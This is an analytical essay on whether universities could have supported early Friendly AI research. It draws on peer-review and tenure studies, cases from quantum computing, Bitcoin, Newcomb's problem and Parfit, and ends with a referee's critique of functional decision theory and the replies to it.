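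Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom that could explain why the same profession accepts novel papers but marks down novel proposals. An idea can surprise people only if they doubted it beforehand. Results in a finished paper can overcome those doubts, but a grant applicant has no results yet. Perfectly fair reviewers could therefore reject a proposal and later accept the paper it would have produced. Such a rejection would still stop a biologist who can't start without the grant. A theorist who already has a salary needs a grant less, and most early work on AI risk was theory.

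If short grants with fixed goals make scientists cautious, longer and looser funding should make them bolder. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested this on American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, supports people for long periods and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, gives grants with short review cycles and defined goals, and is unforgiving of failure at renewal. The study tracked 73 scientists whom Hughes had chosen between 1993 and 1995 up to 2006, and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a special NIH award for promising projects. These sample sizes come from a post on the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *make better science less limits longer time* (2009).

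Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison scientists to resemble the Hughes group and compared how each group's work changed over time. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research changed direction in ways that suggested new lines of inquiry. But Hughes picks its scientists, and it may be good at choosing people who are about to do their best work anyway. The blog Nintil called the size of the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and pointed out that Hughes supports a narrow elite.

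If the effect is even partly real, it supports premise 1, because similar scientists did bolder work under different rewards. It gives less support to the conclusion that AI risk research should bypass academia, since the Hughes scientists were also academics and a more patient funder changed their work.

### Luck in peer review

Researchers also have to allow for chance in peer review. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them. They repeated the test in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported that the committees disagreed on 203 of these, or 23 percent. One committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. If both committees had accepted papers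 at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35 percent of the submissions.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated how often a second committee would disagree with the first at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, using 134,912 public reviews written between 2017 and 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold. These are exploratory estimates by an independent researcher, and the method somewhat underestimated the disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

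Random review decisions don't favor safe papers over daring ones, but they are harder on researchers with few papers. A researcher with six can expect good and bad luck to even out, while a researcher with one depends heavily on who reviews it. She can resubmit it elsewhere, but that takes months of her six years. The 90 percent success rate for safe projects in the example is realistic only if the researcher can resubmit, since NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2021.

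The NeurIPS result also casts doubt on the assumption that one ambitious success is enough for tenure. The committees agreed least about the very best papers. One chose 29 of the 882 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues noted that this choice depends partly on how many people a paper will interest. An assistant professor who stakes her career on one outstanding paper needs others to recognise it as outstanding, and experts apparently find it especially hard to agree on that, so her real chance would be below 19 percent.

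### The complaint that academics want too much novelty

Critics also accuse academia of the opposite fault, caring too much about novelty, and this criticism has some support too. According to *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026), novelty is a particularly prominent criterion for many editors and referees, especially at high-impact journals.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work in academic physics, argued in a 2024 essay, which he called a rant, that academics develop a taste for what a successful paper looks like. It should be clever and new, deal with a fashionable subject, and show that its authors worked hard. He thought that, apart from commercially relevant research, academic success depends almost entirely on impressing one's peers, so an excellent result on a subject they don't care about helps a career about as much as a bad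 result.

One of his examples came from Karnofsky, who had described a researcher's detailed review of the studies on prison and crime. The researcher concluded that the United States could imprison somewhat fewer people with no expected effect on crime, which one would not have guessed from the abstracts. The finding is useful, but many journals rejected the review.

Another example was a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah, Stuart Russell and others on AI systems that learn what a person wants while helping them. Byrnes wrote that referees had criticised it mostly for not being surprising or novel enough. One of them also objected that the main text had no computational results, without explaining what such results would have added. Byrnes first claimed that academic conventions had stretched a short blog post into 22 pages. Shah answered that a post for the same readers would have been about as long,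 and Byrnes corrected the essay. The paper is still a fair example of referees wanting novelty, but it is poor evidence that academic conventions lead authors to pad their work.

Academics can be both too timid and too fond of novelty if they reward novelty within an accepted frame. Byrnes's description of physics fits this. He said physicists shared an unspoken understanding of which questions were live, and competed to say something new about those. That competition rewards neither unoriginal papers nor papers about other questions.

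Three studies suggest that academia rewards moderate novelty. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' data, the papers that did best combined novel and conventional elements. The judges in Boudreau and colleagues' study preferred a little novelty to none but disliked a lot of it. Foster and colleagues found that winners of the most elite prizes, including the Nobel, stood out partly for making new links between chemicals that already belonged to the same cluster of research, where an established community was ready to notice them.

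The idea can explain nearly any rejection, since a familiar paper can be said to lack novelty and a strange one to lack a frame. It is informative only if researchers measure both qualities before they know the decision, as Teplitskiy and colleagues tried to do with reference lists. But reference lists show unusual combinations of existing literatures, so they are not much use for a subject with hardly any literature to combine.

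Premise 1 should therefore be narrowed to the claim that academic careers reward work whose novelty other specialists can recognise and check fairly soon. That is much more generous than the conformity Vance complained of in 2012, but it would not have helped the Singularity Institute much. A paper on Friendly AI in 2008 would easily have been novel, but its author would have had to persuade referees that it belonged to a discussion they already took part in.

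### Tenure as the reply

Academics usually answer that tenure exists to protect people who take risks. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the decision to five years after it. On average, the number of papers they published rose steeply until the year before tenure, then held steady in laboratory subjects and fell in others, such as mathematics and economics.

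After tenure, about two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic, and about a third dropped an old one. Their papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways, but fewer of the papers reached the top 5 percent by citations. One would expect both changes if the professors had started to take bigger risks, so the reply has some truth in it.

Age or growing seniority, rather than tenure, may explain some of the increase in novelty, which rose gradually with no obvious break around the tenure decision, while the number of papers changed abruptly. Tripodi and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation. They also found that professors tend to write their most cited paper before tenure, so the trial period doesn't confine young researchers to work that other scientists ignore.

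The finding most relevant to AI risk is that virtually all the professors kept at least one of their old topics when they took up new ones. A computer scientist who did the same could write an occasional paper on AI risk, but the institute wanted people who would work on little else.

The reply also leaves out how people get tenure. Suppose that 100 assistant professors follow the safe plan in the example and 100 follow the ambitious one. After six years, about 98 of the first group and 19 of the second have tenure, so about five out of six of those with tenure built their careers on safe projects. They are now free to take risks, but they are the people who were most willing to avoid them. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* has the same limitation, since its sample includes nobody who failed to get tenure.

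This filtering can work even if no researcher responds to incentives. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates laboratories that are more likely to pass on their way of working if they earn more credit. If risky projects rarely find support and are hard to publish, the laboratories that pursue them earn less credit, and cautious habits spread. Larger rewards for risky successes make risk-taking more likely to spread. A simulation can show that this process is possible, but not how strong it is in real universities.

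Selection for safe work starts at doctoral admissions. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes are at a disadvantage if they want to change discipline. A recommendation from somebody who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of that disadvantage. A student who wanted to move into AI risk in 2008 could hardly have found such a person, because so few academics published on it.

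The admissions committees may have been right, since the students who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate than the others and no more likely to do exceptional work. *Become a better you* (2021) reports a more encouraging result. It compared scientists' early papers with their later ones and found that the more they had changed direction, the more their impact had grown. But the comparison covers only scientists who kept publishing, so it leaves out those who changed direction and then dropped out of research.

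The mathematical physicist John Baez, a long-serving professor at the University of California, Riverside, used his freedom as an established academic to change fields. He interviewed Yudkowsky for his blog, and LessWrong readers discussed the interview in the thread *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*. When one of them assumed that Baez would go back to his usual work, he replied that he had already given up quantum gravity and n-category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. He had made that decision the previous summer and was interviewing people to help him work out what to do next. The conversation with Yudkowsky had helped convince him that he should not be doing environmentalism in the customary sense and should try something new. He added that the new work ought to involve mathematics, since he had spent 40 years getting good at it.

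Baez did not choose AI risk, for a reason unrelated to referees or tenure. He said that between a tiny chance of doing enormous good, such as preventing a hostile AI from taking over, and a high chance of doing a little good, such as teaching mathematics to students, he might take the second. Some readers objected that a consistent person should maximise expected value. Baez answered that the theory behind this advice assumes a known list of options that one can rank, and that people changing careers don't have one.

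Baez changed fields without needing anyone's approval, as defenders of tenure would expect. He did so after decades in his old fields, and he kept the skills he had built there. Critics would expect academic rewards to keep shaping a career in this way long after they have stopped being a threat. But Baez had also listened to Yudkowsky's case at length, with his job apparently secure, and still preferred to work on something else.

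## Whether universities can host problems without established methods

Premises 2 and 3 both use the phrase "no established methods", and it can mean at least four different things.

A problem sometimes lacks established methods because nobody has a well-defined question. "How do we make a very capable AI good for people?" is important, but nobody can say what a partial answer would look like. Sometimes the question is clear but there is no agreed test of an answer. Philosophers who ask whether it is right to kill one person to save five understand the question, but have no procedure for settling their disagreement. In other cases, researchers can't run experiments because what they want to study doesn't exist yet or is inaccessible. The subject may also fall outside the scope of every journal and department.

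An academic can work around three of these. She can publish in a neighbouring field's journal. She can do theory instead of experiments, as mathematicians do. Without an agreed test, referees can still judge whether an argument is new and valid. A missing question is much worse, because she can't write a grant proposal or give a doctoral student anything definite to do. Premise 2 is plausible mainly when the question is missing.

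### Friendly AI around 2010

Universities had more room for this research than the institute's supporters tended to suggest, although no one could run an experiment on a superhuman AI. *So You Want to Save the World*, Luke Muehlhauser's survey of research questions from around the end of 2011, listed five works to read first. Academics with university posts had written three of them. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote one, which appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the other two. An established philosopher could therefore publish a paper on the subject even though no department specialised in it.

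Some relevant work had also gone unnoticed. In 2011 LessWrong readers discussed a paper by Daniel Dewey about "value learners", AI systems that must learn what they should aim for. One reader later recalled that someone had then found a doctoral thesis from about 2003 containing the basic idea. The reader attributed this to people on the site not having looked at the academic literature before starting.

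The lack of a well-defined question is harder to assess, because some parts of the problem were well defined even though the whole was not. *So You Want to Save the World* asked how an agent can ensure that rewriting its own decision-making process will not lower its expected utility, and how to fix the bugs in timeless decision theory. A logician or a philosopher could work on either question, but it was much less clear how the answers would combine to produce a safe machine. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that new supporters often began by asking what the technical research agenda was. He admitted that the institute had not yet explained much of it, and he thought that much of it should stay secret.

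Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype and a supporter of the institute, gave a similar impression in a phone call with GiveWell's co-founder (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, paraphrased transcript). When asked what useful papers or tools the institute had produced, he said he knew little about its research output and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem.

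Premise 3 is therefore true of Friendly AI as a whole but not of the decision theory and logic within it. A professor who wanted to help in 2011 would have had trouble finding out what to work on, and the institute was partly responsible for that.

### What a field does when it runs out of attainable results

The LessWrong contributor Vladimir_M thought that problems without methods yield plenty of publishable work, whereas Premise 2 is that they yield none. In *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream in Unfamiliar Fields* (2011), he suggested two quick checks for outsiders deciding whether to trust a field's experts.

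The first check is whether the field has "low-hanging fruit", research goals that are both interesting and attainable. If it does, capable people can propose honest work in a grant application and carry it out, so they have no need to invent clever-looking nonsense. If the field has reached a dead end or never had a sound approach, its members will keep producing work that looks like scholarship but has less and less to do with reality, rather than admit the problem and change careers. The second check is whether ideologues or interest groups care about the results. Vladimir_M considered their interest the more serious danger, and he thought macroeconomics failed both checks.

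His evidence was mostly his own reading. As examples of dead ends, he cited parts of theoretical physics, where the Bogdanoff brothers had obtained doctorates and published papers that several physicists could not confidently tell from nonsense. He added some branches of computer science, and nutrition, where sound studies are nearly impossible and plausible-looking ones are easy. His counterexample was historical linguistics, which has reliable methods for working out which languages are related but none for dating the oldest branches of the family trees. Other scientists sometimes publish such dates in prestigious journals, and linguists dismiss these dates while admitting they have nothing better. Linguists can perhaps be this strict because they have so many other questions they can answer.

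Vladimir_M did not apply his checks to AI risk, but they give a different reason for keeping it out of universities. If he was right, a department of Friendly AI founded in 2010 would have published a great deal of mostly worthless work. That contradicts premise 2 but supports the conclusion drawn from it. The same reasoning applies to a private institute, whose staff also have salaries and reputations to keep up.

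One commenter objected that a field can be unsound even when good work is easy to find. Some branches of psychology, the commenter said, have plenty of projects for researchers, yet whole schools of thought rest on single experiments that nobody followed up. Another cited a study in which molecular biologists concentrated on a small set of molecules and ignored the rest. Later evidence supports the point about psychology. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 experiments, and only about 36 percent of the repeats gave a statistically significant result. The original researchers had well-defined questions, standard experiments and plenty of journals. Those conditions make honest work possible, but a field also has to reward people for checking results.

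### Theoretical computer science and the quantum computer

In his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017), Scott Aaronson considered his own field, theoretical computer science, where researchers prove theorems about what computers can do efficiently. This field should pass the first check easily. He wrote that it has an abundance of well-defined problems, and that anyone who solves one gets credit, even a complete outsider. It needs no expensive equipment or ethics boards, so there is almost no barrier to entry.

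Even so, Aaronson asked why his field had not invented Bitcoin or quantum computing. He thought it had supplied some of the foundations for both, but that other people had done the rest. He wondered whether his colleagues valued difficult mathematics too highly compared with simple ideas that change a subject. Some of them had founded a conference, Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, to correct this. He liked the conference but said that it had come to look much like the rest of the field. Most people who submit and review papers for such a conference make their careers in the established field, so it's not surprising that they brought its standards with them.

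If Aaronson is right, when a field has a good supply of clear problems, people compete to solve those and get less credit for thinking of different ones. But quantum computing is weak evidence that universities can't host a new subject. In *Introduction to Quantum Algorithms*, Peter Shor, who discovered the best-known algorithm for a quantum computer, traces the idea to the physicists Paul Benioff, Richard Feynman and David Deutsch and the mathematician Yuri Manin. Feynman was a professor at Caltech, Deutsch was at Oxford, and Benioff worked at an American government laboratory. They were outsiders to computer science but not to academic research. The first commenter under Aaronson's review offered a simple explanation, that the subject needed a kind of mathematics physicists knew better.

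Shor's recollections also give the critics some support. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) says Feynman and Deutsch were both thinking about the foundations of quantum mechanics at the time, and he suspects that this mattered. Physicists who follow the advice to "shut up and calculate" avoid thinking about quantum weirdness, so they may also miss its uses. Feynman himself warned an audience in 1964 against asking how nature can be like that. Shor says this may have been good advice for graduate students, who are unlikely to find anything new in the foundations, but not for tenured professors. Shor heard Feynman lecture on negative probabilities as a possible way around a famous puzzle in the foundations. When Feynman wrote the idea up, he gave a different motivation, and Shor wonders whether he thought the original one too disreputable.

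Computer scientists joined in the early 1990s. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani found a rather contrived problem that a quantum computer seemed to handle better than an ordinary one. Daniel Simon found another, with a much larger advantage. He sent his paper to STOC, one of the field's two leading conferences, but the 1994 programme committee rejected it, although Shor, who was on the committee, had argued for accepting it. Simon presented the work at the other leading conference later that year.

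By then Shor had already used Simon's algorithm, which finds a hidden repeating pattern in a function. He knew that the discrete logarithm, a famous problem in code-breaking, also involves repetition. He told nobody about the work because he thought it was a long shot. He worked at Bell Labs, a company laboratory, where he faced no tenure vote. In April 1994 he solved the discrete logarithm problem, and within days he had a method for factoring large numbers, which would break much of the encryption then in use.

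Academics responded quickly. Shor lists at least five conferences that year that covered his result or quantum computing in general. Many physicists doubted that anyone could build a quantum computer, because quantum states are easily disturbed. John Preskill's *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) quotes two of them calling it the experimenter's "nightmare". But within two and a half years, theorists had proved that a quantum computer can work reliably with faulty parts if the faults are rare enough.

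For the thirteen years before Shor's result, quantum computing had no working machine and no department. It did have an exact question after 1985, when Deutsch described an abstract quantum computer and anybody could try to prove what it could do. Much of the progress came from studying artificial problems with no known use, which academics are often mocked for doing. One committee's mistake delayed a paper by some months, but the small number of people who worked on the subject before 1994 is better evidence for the critics. Nobody knows how many others considered it but decided against it to protect their careers.

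### Electronic cash

Aaronson's other example was Bitcoin. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, had proposed a forerunner of it, b-money, in 1998. In an April 2013 comment, reposted as *Wei Dai's comments on Bitcoin*, he wrote that Bitcoin involved major technical and philosophical advances that had not originated in academia, and that without it the world might have waited another decade for something similar.

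Contributors to the site later made this into a general argument. Academics had written hundreds of papers on electronic cash, but none had proposed anything close to Bitcoin's design. The few people who worked on the problem outside universities quickly arrived at ideas similar to Bitcoin's. One contributor thought decision theory had followed the same pattern. Another replied that most of the ingredients in both cases had come from universities. He or she suggested a narrower claim, that academics can take most of the steps in a field but get stuck at certain ones, which outsiders have to take.

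Bitcoin's design makes it possible to check some of this. Its users share a public ledger of payments that no bank controls. Computers called miners compete to solve puzzles that take a lot of trial and error to solve but are easy to check. The winner adds the next batch of payments to the ledger and receives new bitcoins. If a miner includes a false payment, the others will probably reject the whole batch, and that miner loses the reward.

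Narayanan and Clark (2017), in *ACM Queue*, traced nearly all of these parts to academic literature of the 1980s and 1990s. The ledger comes from papers by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta on proving when a document was created. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, cited these papers. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed such puzzles in 1992 to deter spam, and Adam Back, then a postdoctoral researcher, independently invented a simpler version. The use of cryptographic keys as identities dates to a 1981 paper by David Chaum. Nakamoto's achievement was to fit the parts together so that each supports the others. The puzzles protect the ledger, a safe ledger gives the currency its value, and people solve the puzzles to earn the currency.

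This doesn't quite refute the LessWrong argument, which was about papers on electronic cash, because most of the parts came from papers on other subjects. But it does undermine the claim that outsiders had nearly solved the problem already. Narayanan and Clark point out that b-money and another early proposal, bit gold, had no clear way to settle disagreements about the ledger. If the majority decided, as both proposals seemed to imply, an attacker could invent enough fake participants to outvote everybody else. Nobody has counted the amateurs who worked on electronic cash and failed, so it is impossible to say whether outsiders achieved more for their effort. Nakamoto's identity is also unknown, so he or she may have held a university post.

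The complaint is stronger for the years after Nakamoto published Bitcoin's design in 2008. Narayanan and Clark, both professors, say that academics essentially ignored Bitcoin for several years, and that many argued informally that it couldn't work even though it was already working. They blame resistance to radical ideas from outside, but also Nakamoto, who did not care about peer review and did not fully connect the design to earlier research. They add that universities give too little reward for releasing software or working with practitioners.

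None of this gives premise 2 much support. Researchers on electronic cash had clear questions, mathematical proofs and conferences of their own. They missed Bitcoin because it required combining several fields, and perhaps because their usual methods assumed there would be a bank.

### Newcomb's problem and population ethics

Philosophy provides better tests, because philosophers often have no agreed way to settle a question. William Newcomb, a physicist at another government laboratory, thought up his problem in 1960 and never published it. A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1 million or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

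If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, someone who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. This calculation favours taking only the opaque box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes gives $1,000 more.

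Robert Nozick heard Newcomb's problem from a mutual friend at a party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and wrote about it in his dissertation before publishing "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" in 1969. He presented it as a conflict between two principles. One is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, given what the act indicates about the world. The other, dominance, is to choose an act that does better in every possible state of the world. The *Preface to this edition* (2016) of a Cambridge University Press book says that most philosophers at the time knew Richard Jeffrey's theory, which was behind the first principle. Nozick's readers could therefore see at once that the problem challenged something they accepted.

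Nozick had no solution to Newcomb's problem. He began the paper by saying that his own attempts did not satisfy him and that he hoped publishing the problem would lead someone else to solve it. The paper appeared in a volume in honour of his teacher Carl Hempel, so he probably didn't have to persuade a journal's referees that an unsolved puzzle was worth printing. According to Slate, the problem launched his career, and one philosophy journal described the reaction as "Newcombmania". Amateurs joined the discussion too. In Scientific American (1974), Nozick responded to letters from readers, many of whom objected that dominance applies only when the contents of the box do not depend on the choice. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, note that he returned to the problem once more in 1993.

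Philosophers still don't agree on an answer to Newcomb's problem. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0 percent of professional philosophers would take both boxes and 31.2 percent would take one. Universities have thus supported research for half a century on a question with no experiment to settle it and no accepted way to test an answer. The institute's decision theory grew out of that research.

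Derek Parfit's work on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, is a similar case. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he asked whether a vast number of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number with excellent lives. The answer is yes if outcomes are ranked by total wellbeing, since two trillion people at a level of 1 have twice the total of ten billion people at a level of 100. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He found that the obvious ways to avoid it led to other conclusions that were hard to accept, and he admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided them all. Philosophers have been proposing and criticizing such theories ever since.

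Derek Parfit had unusual freedom to work on problems without established methods. He took his first degree in history, never finished a doctorate, and spent most of his career at All Souls College, Oxford, which has no undergraduates and requires very little teaching. But in the early 1980s the college put off giving him a permanent post until he had published a book, and he then wrote *Reasons and Persons*. Without this ordinary academic incentive, he might have gone on revising the work for years.

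Nozick and Parfit each took a vague difficulty and turned it into a conflict between beliefs that their colleagues already held. Any philosopher could then write a paper defending one side or finding a flaw in someone else's solution, and referees knew how to judge it. Neither man needed equipment or a large grant. But both are famous successes, so their cases don't show how many young philosophers gave up on similar questions. They also worked in a profession that accepts an argument as a result. The parts of Friendly AI that concern decision theory could have developed in the same way, but an engineer can't learn how to give a machine a goal from a better argument about Newcomb's problem.

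### Problems that nobody can divide into tasks

A LessWrong contributor called multifoliaterose raised this difficulty in December 2010 in *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*, which distinguished tasks from problems. Making a sandwich is a task for someone who has the ingredients, tools and know-how, but a problem for someone who lacks any of them. To "taskify" a problem is to break it into pieces small enough for people to make steady progress on them. Multifoliaterose could imagine doing that for building an intelligent machine, but not for making it friendly, and did not see how anyone would begin to get a machine to recognise humans as special. Multifoliaterose doubted that Friendly AI research was a cost-effective way to reduce the risk until somebody had taskified it, but thought that looking for a way to do so might be worthwhile.

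Several readers thought the work had already started. One, who was connected with the institute's visiting fellows, said they had lists of hundreds of subproblems but didn't know which ones needed solving or whether they had phrased them correctly. Another suggested using neuroscience to discover what people value, working out what they would value on reflection, and building a machine with the result as its goal. Each of these steps is about as hard as the original problem. A third proposed using decision theory to find out what information defines a decision problem, then extracting that information from people before designing the machine. The author accepted that the first stage was possible but doubted the later ones.

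One reader also cited the atomic bomb, claiming that in 1939 nobody knew whether an atom could be split, and that six years later there were bombs. The history is wrong, because chemists in Berlin had split uranium at the end of 1938. By the spring of 1939, physicists were measuring how many neutrons each split released to find out whether a chain reaction was possible. They had work to do almost immediately, and many of them did it in universities.

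The author's objection is a problem for premise 4 as well as for the institute's research plan. If Friendly AI could not be divided into tasks, the institute's researchers had nothing definite to do either, and leaving academia would not have given them a method. If it could be divided, the author thought, academics might well take an interest and solve the pieces without the institute's help. That leaves outsiders to divide the problem, which is roughly the role the institute's 2010 plan gave them. At the October 2013 meeting with GiveWell's co-founder, Yudkowsky said his next job was to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI" as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook for the first draft (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

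## What referees and outside reviewers found

Decision theory offers a fair test of whether academics rejected the institute's work because of their incentives or because of its faults. Philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem in print since 1969, so no referee could object that the subject didn't belong in a philosophy journal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, submitted a paper on their new theory to one, which rejected it. One of the referees, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He doesn't normally publish his reports, but he wanted to explain why well-known outsiders were struggling to get their theory accepted in academic philosophy.

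### What the theory tells an agent to do

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares posted online in 2017, develops the idea behind Yudkowsky's 2010 timeless decision theory (TDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the mind of someone predicting her. Under its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), she should consider only what her act can cause.

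The two theories conflict most sharply when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The left box holds $1,000, the right box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the player can see which before she chooses.

| What she sees in the right box | She takes both | She takes only the right box |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Nothing | $1,000 | $0 |

Taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more whatever she sees, so a CDT agent takes both.

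An FDT agent asks what would have happened if following FDT meant taking only the right-hand box in her position. The predictor would probably have foreseen that and filled the box. Taking one box therefore has a much higher expected value, as in the original problem, so she does it even though she can see both sums. If the predictor has made a mistake and the right-hand box is empty, she still takes only that box and gets nothing.

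Blackmail is a similar case. A man will be ruined unless he pays a blackmailer $1. She threatens only people she expects to pay, and she is rarely wrong. A CDT agent pays, but an FDT agent refuses, because if FDT told people to refuse, she would probably never have threatened him. Schwarz thought refusing was insane, since the man is already facing the threat and can't choose not to have received it. But he admitted that neither side could prove the other wrong from neutral premises.

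### Schwarz's objections

He did not count this disagreement as a reason to reject the paper, and said that published papers rarely convince him either. His four standards were that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, be correctly placed in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission after major revisions, but the authors had already revised it once and the editors turned it down.

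His most serious objection was that an FDT agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible. FDT's recommendation for a given problem is a mathematical fact, like the product of 7 and 8. If FDT in fact recommends taking one box, an agent who asks what would happen if it recommended taking both is supposing something like 7 × 8 = 54, which philosophers call a counterpossible supposition. Mathematicians make such suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they then accept every consequence, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that rule, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the right box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, so the agent could not compare her options.

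The agent therefore needs some other rule about what changes and what stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares did not supply one, and they named this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz gave an example of why it matters. Suppose FDT gives one answer to one problem and another answer to a second. If the rule doesn't let the agent hold the second answer fixed when she imagines a different answer to the first, she might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different situation.

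The philosopher James Joyce had proved a representation theorem for CDT. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain basic conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that Joyce's theorem carries over to FDT, but Schwarz doubted this because two of its assumptions seem to fail. Joyce assumed that an agent's probabilities remain consistent after she supposes something, which they arguably don't if she supposes a mathematical falsehood. He also assumed that when she supposes an act, she performs it in the imagined situation. But in the blackmail case, if FDT tells people to refuse, the man probably never receives a threat and so never refuses anything.

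Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote repeatedly that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. Whether it does depends on how performance is measured. A man already facing the blackmailer does better under CDT, because he loses $1 instead of his reputation, but a man known to follow FDT receives fewer threats over his lifetime. Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. A defender of CDT will answer that Newcomb's problem is unfair by this definition, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which she can't control. Schwarz could find a reading on which FDT agents did better in many fair problems, but he thought only someone who already accepted FDT would adopt it.

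He added that an engineer could get many of the same benefits by changing what an agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying will refuse blackmail, and one who cares about her accomplice will not betray him.

The remaining complaints were that the paper neglected other people's work. It did not mention David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", although both closely resemble FDT and start from similar cases. It also criticised CDT but ignored almost all detailed versions of it.

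Most of these objections would be valid even if philosophers had no careers to protect. For example, anyone who wants to apply FDT to a new problem needs to know how to carry out its central supposition. The demand for citations is closer to a professional custom, but citations also help readers find out whether an idea is new.

Incentives may explain more about the authors' choices. Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. An assistant professor would have had a strong reason to keep revising, while Yudkowsky and Soares did not need the publication. All this is one referee's account, and Schwarz works on decision theory himself and thinks FDT is wrong, so he may have found the paper less clear than a sympathetic reader would have. But he also praised Yudkowsky's blog posts and enjoyed *Inadequate Equilibria*, so general hostility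 to outsiders is an unlikely explanation.

### Replies from FDT's defenders

In a reply that LessWrong readers thought highly of, a contributor called dxu argued that the outcome of some problems depends on what a person would do in a situation that never arises. Someone deciding how to answer a blackmailer can't assume that he is the real person, because he may be only the hypothetical person whose reaction the blackmailer is working out. If he would refuse, he is probably hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could change this. He saw roughly what dxu meant but found no argument that it should matter to a rational choice.

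Another commenter, whom Schwarz addresses as James, said he had got the blackmail case wrong. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens people regardless of how they would react, FDT will recommend paying a small enough demand. Suppose ruin costs $100,000 and she threatens everyone who would pay. A person who always refuses loses $100,000 whenever she threatens him by mistake. If she demands $1,000, refusing is the better policy only if she threatens fewer than one in 100 refusers. For a $1 demand, it must be fewer than one in 100,000. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on how reliable she is, but pointed out that FDT still tells people to refuse if she is reliable enough. His example therefore still works, but only if she is far better at predicting how people would react than the story suggests.

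James also compared thought experiments to the small tests that programmers run on their code. One writes the decision theory and the problem as separate programs, then checks whether the theory's answer gets the highest score. He claimed that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that nobody had yet specified FDT precisely enough to write the program. He added that another reason for the theory's poor reception among philosophers was "the hubris with which it is usually defended". Because this last reason has nothing to do with the paper's quality, it gives some support to people who suspect that academics judge manners along with arguments.

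A commenter called D, who did not support FDT, found a case that is a problem for CDT as well. Schwarz developed it into a story about three pilots who fly a plane by majority vote. They reach their conclusions from the same data, and all three know this. Intuitively, they should vote to fly on. But each knows that the other two will outvote her, so her vote matters only in strange circumstances, and CDT seems to imply that she should vote to divert. Schwarz called this perplexing at first glance and noted that it was a relatively easy way to set up a problem like Newcomb's.

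### The dispute over formality

Yudkowsky had heard the complaint about missing detail years earlier, in the LessWrong thread where he predicted that his critics would never run out of demands. He said there that TDT had two main formal parts. The first was an equation containing a "black box" that he had not yet made precise. The second was a causal diagram of the kind developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work he saw no need to write out again. TDT also had to add logical uncertainty to the diagram, meaning uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation. He could describe that addition in words but did not know how to formalise it to Pearl's standard. Schwarz found a similar gap in the later paper.

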